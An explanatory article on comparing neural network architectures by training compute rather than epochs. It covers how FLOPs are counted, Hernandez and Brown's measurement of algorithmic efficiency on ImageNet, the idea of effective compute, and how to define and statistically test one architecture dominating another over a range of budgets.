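# Comparing neural network architectures by training compute, and when one dominates another

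## What does a curve plotted against compute show that a curve plotted against epochs hides?

Comparing neural network architectures requires some measure of how much training each network had. One common measure is the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Another is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The choice can decide the comparison, because an architecture that learns more from each epoch may also need far more arithmetic per epoch. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, plotted the performance of a group of image-recognition networks against compute and found that some outperformed others at every level of compute.

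### What happens in a training run

A network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The output depends on the network's parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, which training adjusts from more or less random starting values. The loss measures how bad the outputs are, and it falls as the network gives more probability to the right answer. Accuracy is a cruder score, the share of test inputs for which the network ranks the right label first. Top-5 accuracy only requires the right label to be among the first five.

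In the forward pass of each training step, the computer runs a batch of examples, say 256 images, through the network. In the backward pass, it works back from the loss, layer by layer, to compute the gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. The optimizer, the rule for changing parameters, then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

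The learning rate sets that distance. Most training runs raise it during a short warmup and then let it decay, because large moves make quick progress at first and small moves let the network settle later. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), for instance, mostly used 3,000 steps of warmup and then a smooth decay to zero, in runs of 250,000 steps. Halfway through a long run, the learning rate is therefore still high, and the network is usually worse than it would be at the end of a run planned to be half as long.

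An epoch is one pass through the training data. The standard ImageNet training set has 1.28 million labelled photographs, so an epoch takes about 5,000 steps with batches of 256. A learning curve plots a run's accuracy or loss as training proceeds. Its horizontal axis can show steps, epochs, hours or arithmetic operations.

### Counting the arithmetic

Our World in Data (2025) defines a FLOP, or floating-point operation, as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format computers usually use for numbers with a fractional part. FLOPs measure the amount of arithmetic done, while FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. An Nvidia H100 chip rated at 989 trillion operations per second can do at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOPs in an hour, and real training runs achieve less (*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, 2026).

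Nearly all the computation in a forward pass is multiplying numbers by weights (the parameters on the connections between layers) and adding up the products. Each connection therefore requires two FLOPs, one multiplication and one addition, and a layer that connects each of N inputs to each of M outputs requires about 2 × N × M FLOPs.

The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this from the chain rule. At each layer, the backward pass computes two gradients of the loss. The gradient with respect to the weights is needed to update them, and the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs is needed to compute the previous layer's gradients. Each takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. The forward pass takes two FLOPs per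 connection and the backward pass takes four, for a total of six, or three times the forward pass alone.

The ratio of two to one is an approximation. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that it can range from one to one up to three to one. The first layer needs only one of the two gradients, because there is no earlier layer to receive the other. Updating the weights also takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter with the simplest optimizer and about 18 with Adam, a popular one. But the update happens once per batch, so with large batches it adds little to the total. Hobbhahn and Sevilla put the ratio close to two to one for deep networks and large batches, and their measurements agreed, although the measuring software miscounted some operations.

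For an image network, then, the training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 3 × forward FLOPs per image × images per epoch × epochs.

Language models allow a shortcut. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most of them have the transformer architecture, in which nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. The forward pass thus costs about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, and forward and backward together cost 6:

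C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in 2020, and it has become standard. In *Scaling*, a university lecture, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) apply it to Meta's LLaMA model, which has 65.2 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and get 5.48 × 10^23 FLOPs. The token count includes every pass over the data. For example, *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission's guidance for companies that must report their compute under the EU's AI Act, lists a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times as trained on about 10 trillion tokens.

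The shortcut of counting two FLOPs per parameter fails for most image networks. A convolutional network, long the usual kind for images, slides a small filter across the picture and reuses the same few parameters at every position, so its forward pass takes much more than two FLOPs per parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends counting connections instead, which works whether or not a network reuses its parameters.

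Even for language models, the factor of 6 assumes a fairly ordinary transformer. It leaves out the attention scores, which compare each token with the others in the text and take more compute as the text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model gives this extra compute as a fraction T/8D of the rest, where T is the text length in tokens and D is the width of the network. At a width of about 8,000, the attention scores take as much compute as everything else once texts reach about 64,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models are another exception because they send each token through only a few of their many blocks. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and putting the total in the formula instead would overstate the compute by a factor of about 18. Such errors can skew a comparison between architectures because they may affect only one side.

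### The factor of two

The most common mistake is to be off by a factor of two when counting operations. Modern chips carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which some people count as one operation. Chip makers count it as two in their speed ratings, and so does Epoch AI. fvcore, a widely used counting tool, counts it as one, and its documentation includes the warning that "Flop is not a well-defined concept". In the forum post *Questions about TorchVision MobileNet V2 GFLOPS in Pytorch website*, a user asks why the site gives 0.3 billion operations for a network whose designers reported 300 million multiply-adds. With both operations counted, the figure should be 0.6 billion.

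The same discrepancy appears in well-known work. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) puts the training of AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, at 470 × 10^15 FLOPs. Hernandez and Brown later put it at 266 × 10^15, even though Hernandez worked on both analyses. OpenAI multiplied by two for the multiply-add and by three for the forward and backward passes, whereas Hernandez and Brown multiplied only by three. The remaining difference comes from rounding and slightly different inputs. Leaving out the factor of two doesn't change the order of networks within a study, provided the study does so for every network, because all the totals are halved. But a comparison can mislead if it takes one network's figure from one paper and its rival's from another.

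A second way of estimating compute is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that speed the run achieved. OpenAI got 500 × 10^15 FLOPs for AlexNet with this method, close to the figure it got by counting operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation* favors counting operations where a paper gives enough detail, because the achieved share of peak speed, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs, is often a guess.

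### One pair of networks, two rankings

In an invented example, two image networks, P and Q, train on ImageNet's 1.28 million images until each reaches 70 percent accuracy.

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, per image | 2 billion FLOPs | 0.5 billion FLOPs |
| Forward and backward pass, per image | 6 billion FLOPs | 1.5 billion FLOPs |
| One epoch | 7.7 × 10^15 FLOPs | 1.9 × 10^15 FLOPs |
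| Epochs to reach 70% | 10 | 20 |
| Training compute to reach 70% | 7.7 × 10^16 FLOPs | 3.8 × 10^16 FLOPs |

Network P looks better on a plot against epochs because it reaches 70 percent in half as many epochs as Q, but a plot against compute shows that Q gets there with half the compute. With the compute Q needs to reach 70 percent, P finishes only 5 of the 10 epochs it needs.

Both rankings come from the same two runs. P needs half as many epochs, but each epoch takes four times as much compute, so P needs twice the compute overall. Hernandez and Brown split their measurements into the number of epochs and the FLOPs per epoch, and the ranking also reverses for two of their networks. ShuffleNet v2 took 20 epochs to match AlexNet and GoogLeNet took 8, but ShuffleNet used about a sixth of GoogLeNet's compute.

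Counting each multiply-add as one FLOP instead of two can change the result of this comparison. P's forward pass contains 1 billion multiply-adds. If someone enters this in the table as 1 billion FLOPs and leaves Q's figure alone, P's total falls to 3.8 × 10^16 and the two networks appear to tie.

Multiplying the number of epochs at each point on a learning curve by the compute used per epoch gives the curve against compute. These plots usually have a logarithmic axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same width, so the multiplication shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its shape. P's curve shifts further to the right than Q's because each of its epochs takes more compute. If both networks used the same compute per epoch, their curves would shift by the same distance and the two plots would show the same comparison between them.

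### What the epoch axis is good for

An epoch plot shows how much a network learns from each pass through the data, which Hernandez and Brown call data efficiency. This matters when examples are scarce or expensive to collect, as with medical scans that a specialist has to label. P may well be the better choice then, although a network eventually learns less and less from further passes over the same examples. The plot doesn't show how much compute each pass takes. An epoch of P and an epoch of Q take up the same width on the axis, even though one uses four times as much compute as the other.

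This omission tends to favour large networks. Kaplan and colleagues found that large language models reach a given loss after seeing fewer examples than small ones do. Making a network bigger can therefore often improve its curve on an epoch plot, even with no new idea in the design. On a compute plot, the bigger network's curve is better only if the network needs few enough examples to offset the extra compute it uses on each one.

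The same thing happens when the horizontal axis counts examples and no data is repeated. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for physicists who train networks to classify the sprays of particles from collisions, sketches the loss of transformers of increasing size against data and then against compute. The larger networks end up with lower loss when plotted against data. Plotting against compute shifts each curve to the right in proportion to the network's size, so the ranking depends on the budget. A small network is ahead at low compute because it has trained on much more data, and larger ones overtake it as the budget grows. The lower edge of the curves is the compute-optimal frontier, the lowest loss that this family of networks can reach at each budget.

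Such frontiers tend to follow a power law, usually written L(C) = F + (K/C)^γ, where L(C) is the loss at compute C, K is a constant, and F is the floor, the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used. The exponent γ sets how fast the loss falls towards the floor. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the distance to the floor by the same proportion, so that distance is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor to their language models' losses, though they expected the trend to flatten eventually, and found an exponent of about 0.05. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

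## What did the first comparison on this axis find?

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure progress in algorithms separately from progress in hardware. They held accuracy fixed and measured how much less compute newer networks needed to reach it. Computer scientists usually judge a sorting algorithm by how the number of operations grows with the length of the list. Problems for neural networks have no equally clear measure of difficulty, so researchers mostly reported progress as higher accuracy and ignored the compute used.

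Comparing compute at a fixed accuracy also avoids the problem that equal gains in accuracy can mean different things. A five-point gain from 94.99 to 99.99 percent removes nearly every remaining error, while one from 89 to 94 percent removes fewer than half. A saving in compute is easier to interpret, since halving the compute means the same thing on any task.

### Sixteen networks and one target

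Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, which had set off the wave of interest in neural networks, as the fixed level. They trained their own copy, which finished at 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with the 83.0 percent reported in the original AlexNet paper. Their copy's accuracy became the target for 15 other networks, published between 2014 and 2019.

Most of the code was already public, taken from the example models of PyTorch, a widely used software library, and from other people's re-implementations of MobileNet and ShuffleNet, two designs meant for phones. The training setup was nearly the same for every network: 90 epochs, batches of 256 images, and stochastic gradient descent, one of the simplest optimizers. The learning rate started at 0.1 for most networks, but at 0.01 for GoogLeNet and VGG-11, which lack batch normalization, a step that rescales the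 values inside a network to keep them in a steady range.

Hernandez and Brown did little tuning. On one network, ResNet-18, they tried three starting learning rates and three amounts of decay, and PyTorch's suggested settings did best. They got the figures for EfficientNet, the newest network, from its designers rather than training it themselves.

The researchers measured each network's compute up to the epoch when it matched AlexNet. They counted arithmetic operations, rather than parameters or another measure of size, because arithmetic usually limited their own research.

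### 44 times less compute

AlexNet took 266 × 10^15 FLOPs to reach the target and EfficientNet-b0, the smallest EfficientNet, took 6.0 × 10^15. That is a 44-fold reduction between 2012 and 2019, which Hernandez and Brown express as a halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical trend of computer chips doubling in efficiency every two years, would have given a factor of 11. (The paper's appendix labels its totals as teraflop/s-days, but they are in units of 10^15 FLOPs. A teraflop/s-day is 86.4 × 10^15 FLOPs, and OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of efficiency records, gives AlexNet's total correctly as 3.1 of them.)

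After AlexNet, five networks each set a new record for the lowest training compute. Each network's total reduction in compute is the reduction in the number of epochs multiplied by the reduction in compute per epoch.

| Network | Year | Epochs to target | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving from cheaper epochs | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
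| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet's factor of 0.38 means that each of its epochs takes about 2.6 times as much compute as one of AlexNet's, which reduces its 11-fold saving in epochs to a 4.3-fold saving in compute. ShuffleNet v2 needs only 4.5 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, but each epoch also takes 5.5 times less compute, so it saves 25-fold in total and overtakes GoogLeNet. MobileNet v1 falls between the two in both epochs and compute.

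The effect is stronger in some networks that never set a record. VGG-11, a plain stack of convolutional layers from 2014, matched AlexNet after 12 epochs instead of 90. But it does about ten times as much arithmetic per image, so it needed 368 × 10^15 FLOPs, 38 percent more than AlexNet. Wide ResNet-50 needed only 7 epochs, fewer than GoogLeNet, but still used more compute than AlexNet.

It is harder to tell which ideas produced the savings. Hernandez and Brown credit batch normalization, sparser connections, residual connections (which add the input of a block of layers to its output), automated search for good designs, and better-chosen network sizes. They acknowledge that a thorough study would have removed these features one at a time while controlling for size. They ran a few such tests. In one, a ShuffleNet without batch normalization failed to learn at all, probably because it needed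 more careful starting values. But most of their evidence is indirect, and the factors in the table reflect the combined effect of all the differences between networks.

### Two cases of dominance

The 44-fold saving compares learning curves at a single accuracy, 79.1 percent. Hernandez and Brown also plotted the whole curve of top-5 accuracy against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis, for six networks: AlexNet, VGG-11, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, MobileNet v2 and ShuffleNet v2. They wrote that "some architectures dominate others", meaning that the dominant network had better accuracy at every amount of training compute. They named two cases, ResNet-50 over VGG-11 and GoogLeNet over AlexNet.

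ResNet-50, a 2015 network with residual connections, beats VGG-11 on everything the paper measured. It needs about half as much arithmetic per image, matches AlexNet in 8 epochs instead of 12, and reaches a final accuracy of 92.8 percent, compared with 86.8 percent for VGG-11. The curves show that VGG-11 is also behind at small compute budgets, which the final accuracies alone could not establish.

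GoogLeNet's lead over AlexNet was less predictable, because AlexNet can process 2.6 times as many images with the same compute and might have been ahead early in training. But AlexNet is never ahead on the plot. Even at the start, GoogLeNet learns enough more from each image to make up for its extra arithmetic.

Hernandez and Brown found that VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach each level of accuracy that AlexNet reached. VGG-11 looks better by other measures. Its final accuracy is higher, at 86.8 percent against 79.1, and it matches AlexNet in less than a seventh of the epochs.

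VGG-11's extra computation is therefore useful only for exceeding the highest accuracy AlexNet reaches. Training VGG-11 for the full 90 epochs takes about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOPs, ten times as many as AlexNet. VGG-11 is the better choice of the two with that much compute, but AlexNet is better with a tenth of it. Neither network dominates the other over the whole range, and the paper does not list them as a case of dominance.

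### How much the setup mattered

The learning-rate schedule had a surprisingly large effect. AlexNet's original schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs, and Hernandez and Brown at first trained the other networks with similar cuts. Many of those networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut, so the results depended more on when the cut happened than on differences between architectures. Hernandez and Brown then switched every network except AlexNet to a smooth decay, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

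The change made no meaningful difference to final accuracy, so comparing finished networks would not have revealed its effect. But for reaching AlexNet's accuracy, it could matter nearly as much as replacing AlexNet with GoogLeNet. Even the smooth schedule was designed for 90 epochs, so a network that reached the target at epoch 8 would probably have reached it sooner on a shorter schedule. Hernandez and Brown therefore expected that tuning the newer networks for this target could only increase those networks' compute savings.

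EfficientNet did get some help of this kind. Its designers repeated the run with one epoch of warmup instead of the usual five, which would have lasted longer than the four epochs counted in the comparison. Because there were so few epochs, the headline figure is also sensitive to a difference of just one. If EfficientNet had needed five epochs, the saving would have been a factor of about 35 instead of 44.

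The figure also depends on AlexNet's training run. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent by epoch 62 and gained another 0.3 points in the remaining 28 epochs. Hernandez and Brown calculate that they would have reported a 30-fold saving if the original AlexNet had stopped at epoch 62. AlexNet's accuracy was rising so slowly near the target that a tiny difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in compute.

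Their translation results have a similar weakness. They estimate that the transformer matched Seq2Seq, an earlier translation system, with 61 times less compute. They counted the compute for all of Seq2Seq's training but only for the first 20 percent of the transformer's run, when it caught up. If Seq2Seq was already close to its final score well before the end, part of the 61-fold difference comes from how long its designers kept training it. The Seq2Seq entry is also an ensemble, several networks trained separately and used together, which takes more compute than training any one of them.

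The comparison also depends on network size. Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 in depth, width and image resolution, and the smaller version reached AlexNet's level with 2.1 times less compute than the standard one. The standard ResNet-50 needs nearly twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach that level, so the smaller version needs slightly less than GoogLeNet. Similarly, the larger of the two ShuffleNet v2 versions they measured needed over 40 percent more compute than the smaller one, even though it took 13 epochs instead of 20.

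AlexNet was already the right size for its accuracy, but the newer networks were larger than they needed to be to match it, so they were at a disadvantage. Network size also limits what the dominance plot shows, because each curve is one run of one network size. The plot supports the claim that ResNet-50 dominates VGG-11, but not that residual networks dominate VGG networks at every budget, since a smaller VGG might do better at small budgets. Comparing whole architecture families requires a frontier over many sizes.

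Hernandez and Brown's copies of the older networks were also imperfect. Their VGG-11 reached 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with 88.6 for PyTorch's example and 93.0 in the original paper. Some of the gap with the original paper may come from testing, since Hernandez and Brown scored each photograph from a single central crop and the VGG paper did not. Their ResNet-50 was only half a point below its published accuracy. If poor training accounts for part of VGG-11's shortfall, the plot somewhat overstates ResNet-50's lead.

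They worried that the rate of progress might depend on the accuracy they had chosen, so they made a rough check at ResNet-50's level, 92.9 percent. They reported that EfficientNet-b1 matched it with 10 times less compute and that the halving time was 17 months, close to the 16 months at AlexNet's level. But OpenAI's list gives the two totals as 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, a ratio of about 23 rather than 10, which weakens the check. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, also cast doubt on the agreement between the halving times, estimating that the halving time can vary about tenfold with the chosen accuracy.

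These totals cover only the final training run. They leave out any automated search for a good design, which can take a great deal of compute. EfficientNet came partly from such a search. The totals also don't reflect the failed attempts that designers avoid when a network trains well under many settings.

### Effective compute

Hernandez and Brown used their result to estimate the growth in what they call effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as larger amounts of compute. OpenAI had earlier found that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. ShuffleNet v2, the most efficient network of 2018, needed 25 times less training compute than AlexNet, from 2012. Multiplying the two figures gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

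The effective compute of a 2018 system is the compute it would take to train a 2012 design to match it, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a post that accompanied the paper, compares this calculation to adjusting money for inflation, because a FLOP achieved more in 2019 than in 2012.

The multiplication applies a saving measured on small image networks to the largest training runs in any field, including game-playing and language systems. Hernandez and Brown call this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, but on balance they think 25 is too low. Their other measurements showed faster progress, including the 61-fold saving in translation over three years and an 8-fold saving in about a year for a Go-playing program. They note that the game results came from single research groups over short periods and may not be comparable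 with progress across a whole field.

They also thought that 44 understated progress on image recognition, because they had not tuned the newer networks for AlexNet's level and their copy of AlexNet probably had better starting values than the original. They added that they didn't count gains from lower-precision arithmetic or better use of the chips, but these save time and money rather than operations, so a count of FLOPs would not include them.

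Their main reason was that the measurement begins with AlexNet. No earlier system had reached its accuracy, so nobody knows how much compute an older method would have needed to match it, and the total leaves out AlexNet's own advance. Hernandez and Brown suggest that a new capability might be worth a factor of 100 or more. They guess that scaling up DQN, a 2013 network for playing video games, to match the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did. Neither figure is based on measurements. The argument makes it plausible that 44 is too low, but gives little idea by how much.

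Researchers still use both the measure and the concept. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, and notes that this assumes parallel curves. If the curves of an old and a new design are parallel on a logarithmic compute axis, the new one reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every level, so a factor measured on a small network also holds for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the curves for transformers and an older kind of language network are not parallel, so the factor changes with the amount of compute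 used.

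## What does dominance mean, and why is it stronger than a ranking by final accuracy?

A precise definition of dominance has to state the range of budgets. Take two architectures, A and B, and write L_A(C) and L_B(C) for the loss each one reaches with training compute C. A dominates B over the budgets from C₁ to C₂ if

L_A(C) ≤ L_B(C) at every C from C₁ to C₂, and L_A(C) < L_B(C) at one or more of them.

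For accuracy, the inequalities are reversed. The curves can be the learning curves of two particular networks or the compute-optimal frontiers of two architecture families. Hernandez and Brown used a slightly stricter definition that allows no ties, but the difference hardly matters in practice because no experiment can distinguish an exact tie from a very small lead.

### The same relation in terms of compute

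You can also read the plot by fixing a loss and comparing how much compute each architecture needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown use both readings, comparing accuracy at each amount of compute in their text and the compute needed for each accuracy in their plot's caption.

The two readings agree as long as loss never rises as compute grows. In real training, loss sometimes rises for a while, but a researcher can keep the best network so far or use less than the full amount of compute. So it makes sense to plot the lowest loss reached with compute C or less, which never rises as C grows.

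If A dominates B and B reaches some loss with compute C, then A's loss at C is at least as low, so A has reached that loss with no more compute than B. Conversely, suppose A reaches every loss that B reaches, using no more compute. Then for any budget C, A reaches B's loss at C using at most C. Since A's curve never rises, L_A(C) ≤ L_B(C) at every budget. If A also reaches some loss with strictly less compute than B, then A's loss is strictly lower than B's at the budget where A first reaches it, so A dominates B.

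A has to match every level that B reaches, even the highest, which is why AlexNet doesn't dominate VGG-11.

### Dominance over a measured range

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for testing new language-model designs. It compares each design with a baseline at five training budgets: 10^18, 3 × 10^18, 10^19, 3 × 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs. If a design wins at all five, the measurements directly support a claim about each of those budgets. Concluding that it also wins at the budgets in between requires only assuming that the performance curves are fairly smooth. Concluding that it wins at 10^24 FLOPs is much riskier, because the curves may cross beyond the last measurement.

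No experiment can show that one architecture is ahead at every compute budget. Economists have a similar problem when they compare income distributions. One distribution stochastically dominates another if, at every income level, the share of people at or below that level is no larger in the first than in the second. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2008) shows that a sample can never establish this over the whole range if incomes vary continuously, because it contains too few people in the tails. Near the very bottom, for example, the test statistic is only about 1, and a conventional test needs at least 1.64. Davidson and Duclos conclude that the only useful claim is restricted dominance, meaning dominance over a stated range of incomes.

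Compute curves also can't distinguish between networks at very small or very large training budgets. With almost no training, every network performs at chance, which is a top-5 accuracy of 0.5 percent on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. At very large budgets, there are no training runs to compare.

### Choosing without knowing the budget

A ranking by final accuracy uses one point from each architecture's curve. These points are often at different compute budgets, for example, when every network trains for 90 epochs. Even if the budgets are equal, the ranking covers only that one budget.

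Suppose someone has to choose between A and B, and knows only that the eventual budget will be between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs. If A dominates B over that range, A is at least as good at every budget in it, so they can discard B. They don't need to guess how likely each budget is, because A's average loss is no higher than B's under any set of probabilities. People who publish an architecture for others to train usually face this uncertainty about the budget. A company also faces it if design work begins before the amount of compute for the final run is decided.

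A ranking by final accuracy doesn't show that one architecture dominates another. If A finishes ahead of B at 10^20 FLOPs, B may still be better at 10^18. Conversely, if A dominates B up to 10^20, then A is at least level with B at 10^20, provided both get the same budget. But if B gets ten times as much compute as A, B may well finish ahead even though A dominates it. The ranking would then be correct about the two finished networks but misleading about which architecture to use.

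Dominance also survives any change of scale that keeps better scores better. Researchers often report a language model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, instead of the loss itself. A drop in loss from 3.0 to 2.9 and one from 2.0 to 1.9 are the same size, but in perplexity the first is a drop of 1.9 and the second a drop of only 0.7. Anyone comparing the sizes of two improvements has to decide which scale is the right one. Anyone asking only which architecture is ahead at each budget does not, because a lower loss always means a lower perplexity. (Switching from loss to accuracy is a different matter, since accuracy is a separate measurement and can move differently.)

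Economists value stochastic dominance for much the same reason. As Davidson and Duclos explain, if one income distribution dominates another, its expected utility is higher for every utility function that increases with income. So people who disagree about how much an extra dollar is worth to a poor person can still agree on which distribution is better.

### Many pairs are incomparable

The disadvantage of dominance is that it is only a partial order. It is transitive, so if A dominates B and B dominates C over the same range, A also dominates C. But often neither of two architectures dominates the other. The following invented losses show how this can happen.

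| Training compute | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOPs | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 10^19 FLOPs | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 10^20 FLOPs | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

R dominates S, so we can drop S. T is worse than both R and S at the smallest budget and better than both at the largest, so it is incomparable with either. A ranking at 10^20 FLOPs would put T first, but T is the worst choice of the three for someone with 10^18 FLOPs.

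Neither R nor T dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on how likely each budget is and how much a given difference in loss matters. A fourth architecture, U, with losses of 3.65, 3.11 and 2.61, would not be the best at any of the three budgets, but neither R nor T would dominate it. If the three budgets are equally likely, U has the lowest average loss, so it would be a sensible choice for someone who has to commit in advance. If perplexity is averaged instead, R comes out slightly ahead of U. When one architecture dominates another, their ranking doesn't depend on the budget probabilities or on whether loss or perplexity is averaged.

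Incomparable pairs can easily be the majority. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) compares several standard classification methods by their performance across a collection of datasets. It found only two pairs in which one method dominated the other, and CART, a classic decision-tree method, was the dominated method in both. No method was clearly the best or the worst. The curves were distributions of performance and did not involve compute, but the requirement was just as strict because one curve had to stay on the same side of the other throughout.

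Wang and colleagues count a new design as an improvement if its compute-optimal curve lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no rival can beat on loss without using more compute. If the whole curve must lie on the frontier, a design that qualifies at least matches the baseline at every budget, so it dominates the baseline unless the two tie at every budget. If only part of the curve must lie there, T and R would each count as an improvement on the other.

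### Known budgets and unlimited ones

If a comparison exists at a reader's exact training budget, the ranking there is all they need. Someone with exactly 10^20 FLOPs should pick T from the table, whatever the results at 10^18, and insisting on dominance could stop them from doing so. But published comparisons rarely use the reader's exact budget. If the nearest results are at 10^19 and 10^20 and the reader has 4 × 10^19, a ranking at either point leaves some doubt about which architecture is better at their budget. Dominance over the range between those points settles the question without another training run.

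Another objection is that someone with unlimited compute needs to know only the best performance an architecture can ever reach. This is also right in principle, and dominance over a measured range doesn't determine that limit. A could be ahead in every experiment so far and still level off at worse performance than B. Only dominance at all budgets would guarantee that A's limit is at least as good as B's.

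But a ranking by final accuracy doesn't show the highest accuracy each architecture can reach either. The final accuracy in a paper is measured at the end of whatever training schedule the researchers chose, such as 90 epochs, and a longer schedule or a larger network might have done better. Estimating the limit requires fitting a curve and extrapolating it, so this objection is more a reason to improve the extrapolation than a reason to rank by final accuracy.

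### Showing dominance with noisy runs

Two training runs of the same architecture with the same budget end with slightly different losses because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. One architecture's curve may therefore lie below another's in the data even if their averages over many runs would cross. Hernandez and Brown's plot has one run per network, so it shows dominance in those runs but not necessarily on average.

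Suppose a researcher trains A and B several times at each of five budgets and wants to claim that A is better at all of them. The null hypothesis is that A is no better than B at one or more budgets. The standard method is an intersection-union test, in which the researcher tests each budget separately and makes the claim only if every test shows that A is significantly better.

This needs no correction for running five tests. If the claim is false, there is at least one budget where A is not better, and the test at that budget has at most, say, a 5 percent chance of succeeding by luck. The chance that all five tests succeed can't be higher than that. Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, apply this reasoning to showing that a product meets several standards at once. They also warn that such tests often have poor power, meaning a low chance of detecting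 a real difference.

If each test has 80 percent power and the tests are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. So even if A is better at every budget, the researcher will fail to show it about two times out of three. The FDA, the US drug regulator, faces the same problem with drugs that must work on several symptoms, such as migraine treatments that have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. In its 2022 guidance on clinical trials, the FDA gives the figure for two independent outcomes, 64 percent. It recommends larger trials and rejects loosening the standard for each outcome.

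With five budgets, each test would need about 96 percent power to bring the overall chance back to 80 percent. Under the usual approximations, that takes nearly twice as many training runs at every budget. The 33 percent figure also applies only if each budget has separate runs. If the researcher reads all five points off the same learning curves, the tests will tend to succeed or fail together, and the overall chance will usually be between 33 and 80 percent.

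Power is rarely the same at every budget, and the overall power depends most on the budget where the curves are closest. With 99 percent power at four budgets and 30 percent at the fifth, the overall power is 29 percent. Adding runs where the curves are closest would be more efficient than spreading them evenly.

### Failing to find a crossing

It is much easier to report that no crossing turned up than to establish dominance. The researcher assumes that A dominates B and rejects this only if B is significantly better somewhere. Davidson and Duclos note that most tests of stochastic dominance worked this way, and that such a test can contradict dominance but can't establish it. They recommend assuming nondominance instead, so that if the data rule it out, only dominance remains. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) also starts from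 nondominance, and its review of earlier work names only a few other tests that do.

Suppose A's loss is 0.10 lower than B's at a small budget and 0.01 lower at a large one, and each difference has a standard error of 0.02. B is not significantly better at either budget, so the data don't contradict dominance. But A's lead at the large budget is only half a standard error, so the data don't rule out a crossing there either. Finding no crossing is therefore only weak evidence of dominance. With fewer runs, the standard errors would be larger and a crossing would be harder to detect, so weaker experiments are less likely to contradict dominance.

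This is a risk in machine learning, where experiments are often small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of language-processing research, points out that the field had paid little attention to statistical power, and warns that experiments with low power miss many real improvements and exaggerate many of the differences they do find.

Results from a single run of each architecture at each budget can also seem more convincing than they are. If A and B were identical, A would win at all five budgets by luck only one time in 32, or about 3 percent. Five wins are therefore decent evidence that the two differ, but not evidence against a crossing. If A is far ahead at four budgets and exactly level at the fifth, it will win all five comparisons about half the time.

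A researcher who claims that a crossing exists does need to correct for the number of tests. One budget where B is significantly better is enough to refute A's dominance, and testing five budgets gives five chances of finding one by luck. With a 2.5 percent chance of error at each budget, two identical architectures would produce at least one false win for B about 12 percent of the time.

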